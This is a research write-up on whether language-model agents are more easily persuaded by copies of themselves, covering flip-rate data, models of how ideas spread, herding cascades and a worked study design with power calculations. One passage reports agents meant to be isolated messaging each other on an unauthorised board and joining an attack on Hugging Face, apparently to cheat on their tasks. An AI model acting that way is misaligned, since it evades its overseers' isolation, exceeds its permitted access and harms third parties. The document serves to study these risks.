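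A reader that has only the two answers should discount a copy of itself that agrees with it and treat a copy that disagrees like any other equally accurate model. Being told that it reached a different answer earlier should therefore make the reader less sure, and some of Nikeghbal's 7.1-point rise may be a reasonable response to a misleading note. The same update would be reasonable if the note named another equally accurate model, so only the difference between the effects of the two labels would be a bias. Any effect of Soffer's colour labels would be a bias, because membership of Group Blue is no evidence of who is right.

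An argument gives the reader more to evaluate than an answer does. The purchasing agent can check whether a paragraph's reasoning holds up, and the author's identity shouldn't change the result. Identity matters for claims the agent can't check, such as a report that the cheaper supplier's parcels arrive late. If a copy has read delivery records that the agent hasn't, its report deserves weight because of those records. An agent's own earlier notes may deserve extra weight for the same reason, if it wrote them with evidence it can no longer see. But the same model will also argue for the expensive supplier if instructed to, as Nikeghbal's models argued for wrong answers on request. To judge such a report, the agent needs to know what the author saw and who instructed it, and it can't learn either from the model's name.

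## Whether the effects are large enough to matter between agents

The purchasing agent in the running example switches suppliers 2 percentage points more often when a copy of itself wrote the paragraphs than outside readers' responses would predict. This bias is small in a single decision, but it could matter if the other influences on the agent were equally small, or if the effect grew as agents passed messages to each other.

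### The sizes on one scale

Nikeghbal and colleagues measured most of these influences as flip rates, so their sizes are comparable:

| What changes | Effect on the flip rate (points) | Range across readers |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's own model writes the argument, with no label | +1.6 on average | −4.0 to +10.2 |
| A note says the reader wrote the argument | +7.1 on average | +0.5 to +18.7 |
| The strongest argument in a pool replaces the own model's | +11.3 on average | +2.4 to +23.6 |
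| A different subject | 11 (standard deviation) | |
| A different author | 13 (standard deviation) | |
| A different reader | 32 (standard deviation) | |

The last three rows show how far a typical subject, author or reader is from the average one. They come from the team's reported shares of variance, scaled to the 32-point spread between readers. The figure for authors is uncertain because the team also reported that a reader's flip rate differed by at most 10 points between authors, which would imply a standard deviation of about 5.

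The own-model premium is the smallest entry, and its rough interval, from −3 to +6 points, includes zero. The order is the same in the experiment by Laustsen and colleagues, which measured influence on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation was 0.19 for how easily readers were influenced and 0.10 for how strongly authors influenced them, while the premium was about 0.01.

The 11.3-point increase comes from MaxFlip, a set of arguments that Nikeghbal's team selected from its own experiment by keeping, for each question, the one that made the most models abandon the correct answer. The average flip rate was 61.5% with these arguments, compared with 50.2% with arguments by each reader's own model. Qwen3.5 9B's rate rose from 45.8% to 69.4%, while GPT-5.1's rose only from 21.3% to 23.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

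This gain probably overstates what a better author could achieve. The team chose the arguments by their effect on the same seven models it then tested, so some may work only on those models. The pool also held arguments for every wrong option, so part of the gain comes from picking the most tempting wrong answer. But even half of the gain would be more than three times the average premium. GPT-5.1 wrote the largest share of the set, 24.4%, so for any reader at least three quarters of the selected arguments came from other models.

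A group of agents may similarly select persuasive arguments without anyone planning it. If agents repeat the arguments that persuaded them, the most persuasive ones circulate longest, whoever wrote them.

Several well-known results can't go in the table because they are on other scales. The self-label raised scores by 0.43 on a 7-point scale in Chae's experiment, and Ansari's judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places too high. Neither number converts into a flip rate, because that depends on how many decisions are close enough to be reversed, which the rating experiments did not measure. For example, adding 0.43 to the expensive supplier's rating reverses the purchasing agent's choice if the cheaper supplier is rated 5.5 and the expensive one 5.2, but not if the ratings are 6 and 4.

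### A simple model of spread

If every agent that accepts an idea passes it to *c* other agents, and each of them accepts it with probability *p*, one agent persuades *c* × *p* others on average. When this product is below 1, each round persuades fewer agents than the last and the idea dies out, but when it is above 1, the idea can keep spreading. Epidemiologists use the same product for infections and call it the reproduction number.

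With four readers per agent, the threshold is a *p* of 25%:

| *p* | Source of the figure | *c* × *p* | Average number persuaded after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.4% | GPT-5.1, no label | 0.94 | 8 |
| 25.0% | The same plus a premium of 1.6 points | 1.00 | 11 |
| 30.4% | GPT-5.1, self-label | 1.22 | 35 |

The last column includes the agent that started the idea. These are averages, and an idea above the threshold can still fail early. At 30.4%, the first agent has a 23% chance of persuading none of its four readers. The probability *q* that the idea eventually dies out solves

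*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)⁴

which gives 0.58, so about 42% of such ideas keep spreading.

GPT-5.1 is a favourable example because its flip rate is just below 25%. At four readers per agent, it is the only one of the seven models that the self-label moves above the threshold. Four of the others are already above it without the label, and Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B stay below it even with the label. The number of readers matters about as much as the label. A fifth reader per agent raises GPT-5.1's product from 0.94 to 1.17 without the label.

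A premium of *d* changes whether an idea spreads only if *p* without the premium lies between 1/*c* − *d* and 1/*c*. For a premium of 1.6 percentage points and four readers, that range is 23.4% to 25.0%. Outside it, the premium changes only how fast the idea grows or fades.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

This model of how an idea spreads assumes that readers respond independently, but copies of the same language model don't. Nikeghbal's team ran its models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word and so gives nearly the same answer every time. The 23.4% is therefore the share of questions on which a model is persuaded, not each copy's separate chance of being persuaded on any question. If four copies read the same argument in the same context, either all four accept it or none does. All four would accept it on 23.4% of questions, compared with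 0.3% if they responded independently. There is then no threshold that determines whether the idea spreads, because every copy accepts it on some questions and none does on the rest. The self-label adds 7 percentage points to the share of questions on which every copy accepts it.

Agents in a working system differ more than this because they have different conversation histories and usually run with some randomness. Randomness alone has little effect. When Laustsen's experiment sampled each answer ten times, five of the seven models gave the same label every time on at least 92% of the items in every task.

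An idea's effect on an agent can also depend on how many other agents endorse it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told an agent how many of its 10 peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. This probability followed an S-curve as the number of endorsements rose. For a plausible claim, it reached 50% with 3 endorsements if the peers were experts and about 9 if they were unreliable. A label that makes a copy look like a reliable source could therefore have a large effect by reducing the number of endorsements an idea needs.

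An S-curve also changes which networks spread an idea furthest. If one message is enough to persuade, clusters of agents that all talk to each other slow an idea down, because its messages keep reaching the same agents. Under an S-curve, those repeated messages can help persuade them. When Banerjee and Moghaddas let 30 agents influence each other over networks, claims near the threshold reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones with equally many connections. They also added permanent believers until the whole group accepted a claim, then removed them. The group kept the claim, even though it had needed a lot of support to take hold. The experiment used two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, and showed agents counts of endorsements instead of arguments.

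Not every persuaded agent passes an idea on. If only 80% do, GPT-5.1's product with the self-label falls from 1.22 to 0.97, below the threshold. It is also hard to tell whether an agent has passed an idea on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents, in which one or two agents had instructions to argue for a policy position. The other agents explicitly reversed their position in only 0.18% of their messages, although their measured beliefs shifted much more. They could also spread a view by liking or reposting a message, so counting only the agents that argue for an idea would miss some of its spread.

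Quiz answers are also a poor substitute for behaviour. In the debates that Geng's team ran, GPT-5's actions shifted less than its stated views, so an idea could spread more easily in what agents say than in what they do. Multiplying the average flip rates that Nikeghbal's team found by four readers per agent gives 0.84 for elementary mathematics and 3.23 for moral disputes. In a typical group of agents, whether a false idea spreads depends on the topic far more often than on a few points of extra persuasion from same-model arguments.

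### Repeated exposure

A small persuasive advantage for copies can matter more if agents see many messages on the same subject. Suppose a message from another model persuades a reader 2% of the time and a message from a copy does so 3% of the time. If each exposure is independent, 50 messages would persuade 64% of readers in the first case and 78% in the second, so the gap grows from 1 point to more than 14.

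The social-network simulations offer some support. They covered 55 policy statements and four models, and each run lasted ten rounds with every agent using the same model. When two agents argued for opposite sides, each message another agent saw directly from one of them was associated with a shift of 0.0025 to 0.0069 in the recipient's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over about 50 messages from each side, this added up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Messages relayed by other agents usually had a much smaller effect, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro a relayed message against the policy had about as much effect as a direct one.

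These numbers are associations, because an agent's place in the network, rather than random assignment, determined both its starting belief and which messages it saw. With only one persuader, the effect per message was close to zero and changed sign between models, even though 53.4% of the GPT-4o agents moved towards the persuader and ended up on its side. So the belief changes don't add up message by message. The calculation with 2% and 3% also holds only if each message is a new chance to persuade, and a model that has rejected an argument once may reject it every time.

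### Cascades and the models that steer a group

Groups of copies can herd toward the same choices without reading any arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had each agent choose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decide which songs to recommend. In some populations, later agents saw how many recommendations each song already had. The researchers ran 13 models separately, with 168,480 agents in all.

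Agents that saw the recommendation counts chose differently from agents of the same model that did not. On average, they diverged about nine times as much as people did when the songs appeared in random order, and about four times as much when the most recommended songs came first. These multiples are rough because the human figures come from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved closer to the ranking that people gave without seeing counts. The model populations showed no consistent correction like this.

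Stronger models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when the list was in order of popularity. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the 13 tested and may do better. The agents saw only numbers, so the cascades can't have come from a preference for their own model's writing. The cascades might be milder in a mixed population, though, which Hashemi's team did not test.

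Mixed groups show which model's view tends to win. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 24 agents choose among three meaningless five-letter labels. Eight agents ran on a large model, eight on a medium one and eight on a small one, all from the same family. Each agent's memory began with 20 copies of its model's label. At each step, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory in place of the oldest entry.

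Across seven model families, with 108 trials each, the group settled most often on the strongest model's label. In a version with two labels, the group chose the larger model's label between 67% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When three models of similar size came from different families, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, with no clear winner.

Minegishi and colleagues attribute the larger models' success to consistency. A larger model repeats the majority label in its memory more reliably, so the labels it receives from others change its output less. In that account, a model that resists changing its answer gains influence because it keeps sending the same message until the others adopt it. This helps explain why results in the other experiments depend so much on which model is the reader. The labels carried no style or author's name, so the large model steered the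 group without any added persuasion from a shared model.

A more direct measurement in a group looks possible. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports a network of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A fitted rule for how agents update their answers predicted their next answers to new questions with about 80% accuracy, counting both answers equally. Fitting such a rule with separate strengths of influence for neighbours on the same model and on the other model would show whether copies influence each other more.

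### Shared weaknesses

If a false claim spreads through ten copies of one model, the copies may have accepted it because their own model wrote it. Or they may all lack the fact that refutes it, in which case the same claim from a competitor's model could have spread just as far.

Anthropic supports the second explanation by pointing out that agents on one model tend to act alike, so many are likely to make the same bad decision. In one set of its experiments, agents in a swarm could build anything, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws three-dimensional scenes, or a compiler that could compile itself. The agents on similar projects then hit similar failures. In another, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all made the mistake of constantly asking to run their jobs, though no one had persuaded them to. One run had 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs.

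Laustsen's results also fit this explanation. After exchanging answers, pairs of agents running the same model did worse at the tasks than mixed pairs. The comparison is uneven because copies could only disagree on items where the model was unsure, but we would expect this result if a copy rarely knows anything the reader doesn't.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same false claim, argued either by the copies' own model or by a competitor's, to a group of copies and to a group of different models. If the copies share a weakness, the claim should spread further among them than in the mixed group, whoever wrote the argument. If they favour their own model's text, the claim should also spread further among them when their own model wrote the argument. Removing authorship labels or rewording messages would reduce a bias towards copies but leave a shared weakness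 in place. Adding readers from other developers could reduce both, though Minegishi's results suggest that the group may then follow whichever model is strongest.

No record from a deployed system appears to separate the effect of authorship from that of shared weaknesses. The closest large case is an OpenAI evaluation that went wrong in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part.

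About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model, so most of them were reading messages from copies of themselves. But they also had the same kind of task, which was often impossible, and believed the attack would help them cheat on it. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which could also explain why they joined. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and read a board written mostly by the other model. If the Sol agents joined as readily under the same conditions, that would be weak evidence against an own-model premium, because the same developer trained both models.

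## A worked study, with sample sizes

A team of two or three people could measure the own-model premium with eight models, 300 questions and about 137,000 model calls, compared with more than 500,000 calls in the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues. The design below measures how often a reader model drops its first answer after reading an argument for the other answer, and whether it does so more often when the same model wrote the argument.

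### Who writes the arguments

Two models from each of four developers act as both authors and readers, so every reader sees arguments by its own model, the other model from the same developer, and six models from other developers. This lets the additive model separate an own-model premium from a family effect. Eight models is also above the minimum of five, below which results only describe the models tested, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025).

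The team has to choose the developers carefully, because current models are good at telling which developer's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single story, news article or op-ed and asked which AI model had written it. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. GPT-6.1 Sol managed 59%. The models were much worse at naming the exact model. Fable 5.2 got it right for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A reader may therefore recognise its developer's writing but not its own, in which case a sibling's arguments would get the same benefit as a copy's. A 70-word argument gives fewer clues than an op-ed, and the study doesn't ask the reader who wrote it, but the team can't assume that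 leaving out the label hides the author.

Some models also write like another developer's models. The same three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, perhaps because Moonshot trained it on Claude's output. In a study that included Claude, Kimi K3 would behave partly like another Claude model. The earlier Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 are a better fourth pair alongside two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because Fable 5.2 attributed 93% and 77% of their texts, respectively, to Moonshot.

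People write 200 arguments covering 100 of the questions, which takes about 33 hours of paid work at ten minutes per argument. The team can use a strong model to check that the writers didn't use a chatbot. In Desai's tests, Gemini 4 Carbon mistook only one of 9,687 human documents for AI text. The premium doesn't depend on the human arguments, so a team short of money can leave them out.

### Questions and assigned sides

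Each question has two options and a known answer, and every author argues for both options, so what an author defends doesn't depend on what it believes. The reader answers the question, sees an argument for the option it rejected, and answers again with its first answer still in view. The team collects each first answer once and reuses it for all authors, so every author's arguments are tested against the same first answers.

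A reader that starts with the right answer sees an argument for a wrong one, and a reader that starts with a wrong answer sees an argument for the right one. Both directions matter because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, a one-sided argument can move a reader that cannot evaluate it. If readers get two thirds of the 300 questions right, each combination of author and reader has about 200 trials with an argument for a wrong answer and 100 with an argument for the right one. A pilot with an author from outside the study can find questions hard enough to produce this split.

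The correct option comes first in half of the questions, and the order of options in each question is the same for every author. Showing every question in both orders would double the number of trials, and a new question adds more information than repeating an old one with its options reversed.

Nikeghbal's team set strict writing rules, such as a ban on hedges, which remove some of each model's style and could hide an effect of familiar wording. In this study, the models writing the arguments are told only to make the strongest case in 60 to 80 words. If one model refuses a question, the researchers drop that question for all the models. If each of eight models refuses 3% of the questions, about 78% remain, so the researchers should start with about 400.

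### Original and reworded text

A model from a fifth developer rewrites every argument, including those written by people. Two more outside models check that each rewritten argument makes the same points as the original. In the research-proposal test by Chae and colleagues, the rewriter and judge came from the same developer, because one Claude model rewrote proposals that another Claude model judged.

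Rewriting may not hide the author completely. In Desai's experiment, Opus 5.5 could name the human author of 16.8% of Reddit comments, and of 10.4% after Gemini 4 Argon disguised them. The team should therefore show each reader 25 arguments by each author in each wording, in separate conversations, and ask which developer wrote them.

### One item in every condition

The sample question is a version of the purchasing agent's choice. Alder charges £10.00 a lamp and 8% arrive broken. Birch charges £10.60 and 2% arrive broken. Neither refunds broken lamps. Which supplier costs less per working lamp?

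The answer is Birch, at £10.60/0.98 = £10.82 against £10.00/0.92 = £10.87. These arguments are shorter than the real ones would be:

| Argument | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| For Alder (wrong) | Choose Alder. Breakages add 8% of £10.00 to its price, which is 80p, and 2% of £10.60 to Birch's, which is 21p. That makes £10.80 against £10.81. | Alder is the better buy. Once you allow for breakages, its lamps cost 80p more and Birch's 21p more. The totals are £10.80 and £10.81. |
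| For Birch (right) | Choose Birch. At Alder, £1,000 buys 92 lamps that work, or £10.87 each. At Birch, £1,060 buys 98, or £10.82 each. | Birch is the better buy. A working lamp costs £10.82 there (£1,060 for 98) and £10.87 at Alder (£1,000 for 92). |

The argument for Alder is wrong because the replacements for broken lamps can break too. A reader that first chose Birch sees this argument, and a reader that chose Alder sees the one for Birch. One sentence introduces the argument and names its author:

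| Stated author | Introduction |
|---|---|
| None | Here is an argument for the other supplier. |
| You, earlier | Here is an argument for the other supplier, which you wrote in an earlier session. |
| A copy of you | Here is an argument for the other supplier, written by another instance of the same model as you. |
| Another model | Here is an argument for the other supplier, written by a model from another developer. |
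| A person | Here is an argument for the other supplier, written by a person. |

The main comparison is between the labels "a copy of you" and "another model". The version with no label is not a neutral midpoint, since in Germani and Spitale's experiment, naming a person and naming a language model both moved a model's agreement in the same direction.

Every reader runs with its reasoning mode off and on. With two starting answers, two wordings, five labels and two modes, the lamp question has 40 versions per author, but not all of them need to be run. Testing the labels takes only 100 questions in the original wording, with arguments by the reader's own model and by one model from another developer.

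| Part of the study | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Writing: 8 authors × 400 questions × 2 sides | 6,400 |
| Rewriting, including 200 arguments by people | 6,600 |
| Two checks of each rewritten argument | 13,200 |
| First answers and two controls: 8 readers × 300 questions × 3 × 2 modes | 14,400 |
| Unlabelled model arguments: 8 readers × 8 authors × 300 questions × 2 wordings × 2 modes | 76,800 |
| Arguments by people: 8 readers × 100 questions × 2 wordings × 2 modes | 3,200 |
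| Labels: 8 readers × 2 authors × 100 questions × 4 labels × 2 modes | 12,800 |
| Naming the developer: 8 readers × 8 authors × 25 arguments × 2 wordings | 3,200 |
| Total | 136,600 |

One control asks the question again with no argument, and the other states that the other option is correct without giving a reason.

### How many models and questions

Żatuchin gives a formula for the standard error of the average premium in a crossed study:

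standard error = √((*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / (*k* − 1))

Here *k* is the number of models, *n* the number of trials in each cell and *p* the typical switching rate. The cell noise *s* is how far a cell departs from the additive model for reasons other than chance in the trials, so more trials don't reduce it. Żatuchin estimates *s* at 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

With 8 models, 200 trials per cell and *p* = 0.7, the calculation is

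√((0.037² + 0.7 × 0.3/200)/7) = √(0.00242/7) = 0.0186

A premium of 5 points is 0.05/0.0186 = 2.69 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate above 1.645 standard errors, so it detects the premium 85% of the time. Żatuchin's table gives 86% because he used an unrounded *s*.

| Models | Trials per cell | Trials in total | Chance of detecting 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
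| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 65% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 84% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 85% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

A study with eight models has as much statistical power as one with five while using about a sixth of the trials. The study above has only 100 trials per cell on arguments for right answers, which lowers its chance of detecting a 5-point premium on those arguments to 73%.

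Detecting the 1.6 points in Nikeghbal's data takes far more. For an 80% chance, the standard error has to be 1.6/2.49 = 0.64 points. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 1,000,

*k* − 1 = (0.037² + 0.25/1,000)/0.0064² ≈ 39

so the study needs about 40 models. Four independent sets of questions divide the variance by four, and then 11 models are enough. If one reader has the same odd response to one author on all four sets, they aren't independent and the saving disappears.

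The weakest part of these calculations is *s*, which comes from models choosing between descriptions rather than changing their answers. Even among those choices, it ranged from about zero for paper abstracts to 2.6 points for products and 5.9 for films. The variance shares that Nikeghbal's team reports suggest that *s* is about 5 points for flip rates. If so, the eight-model study would detect a 5-point premium 72% of the time, and detecting a 1.6-point premium on one set of questions would take about 67 models. The team running the study should re-estimate *s* from its own table before interpreting a null result.

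Repeating a question doesn't add a full new trial either. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect judges, has 8,387 scores on only 63 items and estimates an effective sample size of about 870. The correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of trials per item and *r* is the correlation between them. If a team asks 200 questions five times each and *r* is 0.8, its 1,000 trials count as about 240 independent ones.

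Two other comparisons are less precise than the average premium. The standard error of the difference in persuasiveness between a model's own arguments and its sibling's is √(2/*k*) times the cell's total noise, or 2.5 points here. The study would therefore detect a 5-point difference 65% of the time. For a single model's premium, the standard error is at least 5.6 points. A team that cares only about the model behind its purchasing agent needs several independent sets of questions, because one table is too imprecise to give a useful answer.

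Label effects take fewer trials to measure, because the reader sees the same text under both labels. The noise depends on how often the two labels lead to different answers. If the answers differ in 15% of 200 trials, the standard error for one reader is √(0.15/200), or 2.7 points, compared with 5 points for two separate samples. But readers vary a lot. In Nikeghbal's experiment, the rise from the self-label had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across seven readers, so an average over eight readers would have a standard error of about 2.5 points no matter how many questions they answered.

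### Deciding in advance what is too small to matter

Suppose the study finds a premium of 1 point that is not statistically significant. This alone doesn't show that the premium is negligible, because a study too small to detect a meaningful premium could give the same result. To show that, the team has to choose the smallest premium that would matter before it collects data, and then test whether the results rule out a premium that large.

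The usual method is an equivalence test, which the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes as two one-sided tests, one against the limit and one against an equally large effect in the other direction. Only the upper test is needed here, since the worry is that copies persuade each other too easily. The premium passes if the upper end of its 90% confidence interval is below the limit.

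A limit of 5 points is reasonable for this study. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used the same figure because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it repeated the test at 3 and 7. In Nikeghbal's data, the models writing the messages differ in strength by a standard deviation of at least about 5 points, so a smaller premium would matter less than which model wrote the message. A system close to the threshold at which an idea keeps spreading needs a stricter limit, but halving the limit to 2.5 points raises the number of models needed from 8 to 29.

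With a standard error of 1.86 points, the possible results look like this:

| Estimated premium | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.1 to 4.1 | Smaller than 5 points |
| 2.5 | −0.6 to 5.6 | Inconclusive |
| 3.5 | 0.4 to 6.6 | Above zero, but may or may not matter |
| 8.5 | 5.4 to 11.6 | Large enough to matter |

The estimate has to be below 1.9 points to pass. That happens 85% of the time if the true premium is zero, but only 57% of the time if it is 1.6 points. Nikeghbal's results are inconclusive by this test, because their 90% interval reaches about 5.4 points.

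A team that wants to rule out a premium of 5 points or more in both directions has a 70% chance of doing so when the true premium is zero. The sample-size formula in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) is meant to give an 80% chance, but it doesn't account for the need to pass both tests. With the sample size it gives, both tests pass only 60% of the time when the true difference is zero, and reaching 80% takes about 38% more questions.

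Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none used a limit set in advance. A limit chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough for the claim to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but don't show that the remaining ones are negligible. Żatuchin's upper bound of 4.2 points on the pooled premium is best read as an exclusion bound too.

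The team should also name one main result in advance. Two wordings, two directions and two reasoning modes give eight premiums. If these were independent and all truly zero, the chance of at least one looking significant would be 34%. The best choice is the premium for unlabelled arguments in their original wording, for wrong answers, with reasoning on, since that is closest to how agents encounter each other's messages.

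### How the study can fail

Most of these failures leave a trace that the team can look for before it calculates a premium:

| What goes wrong | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| A reader gives in to almost every argument, or to none | Its flip rate is above 90% or below 10% for all authors, and its premium may change sign between points and log-odds |
| A reader defers to any disagreement | Claims without reasons change its answer as often as full arguments |
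| A reader's answers are unstable | It changes many answers when asked again with no argument |
| A reader favours one position | It picks the first option far more or less than half the time |
| Authors refuse different questions | The number of arguments varies by author, and the gap between authors changes on the questions they all argued |
| Rewriting weakens one author's arguments | All readers, not just that author's own model, change their answers less often afterwards |
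| Rewriting doesn't hide the author | Readers still name the right developer more often than the 25% expected by chance |
| A model from another developer writes like the reader's own | Readers attribute its arguments to the wrong developer, and its cells resemble the sibling's |
| A provider updates a model during the study | Fifty fixed prompts, rerun every week, give different answers more often than the no-argument control does |
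| One model produces the whole premium | Leaving it out as author and reader brings the average close to zero |
| The analysis treats every trial as separate evidence | The standard error is far below the formula's, and cells vary much more than chance in the trials allows |
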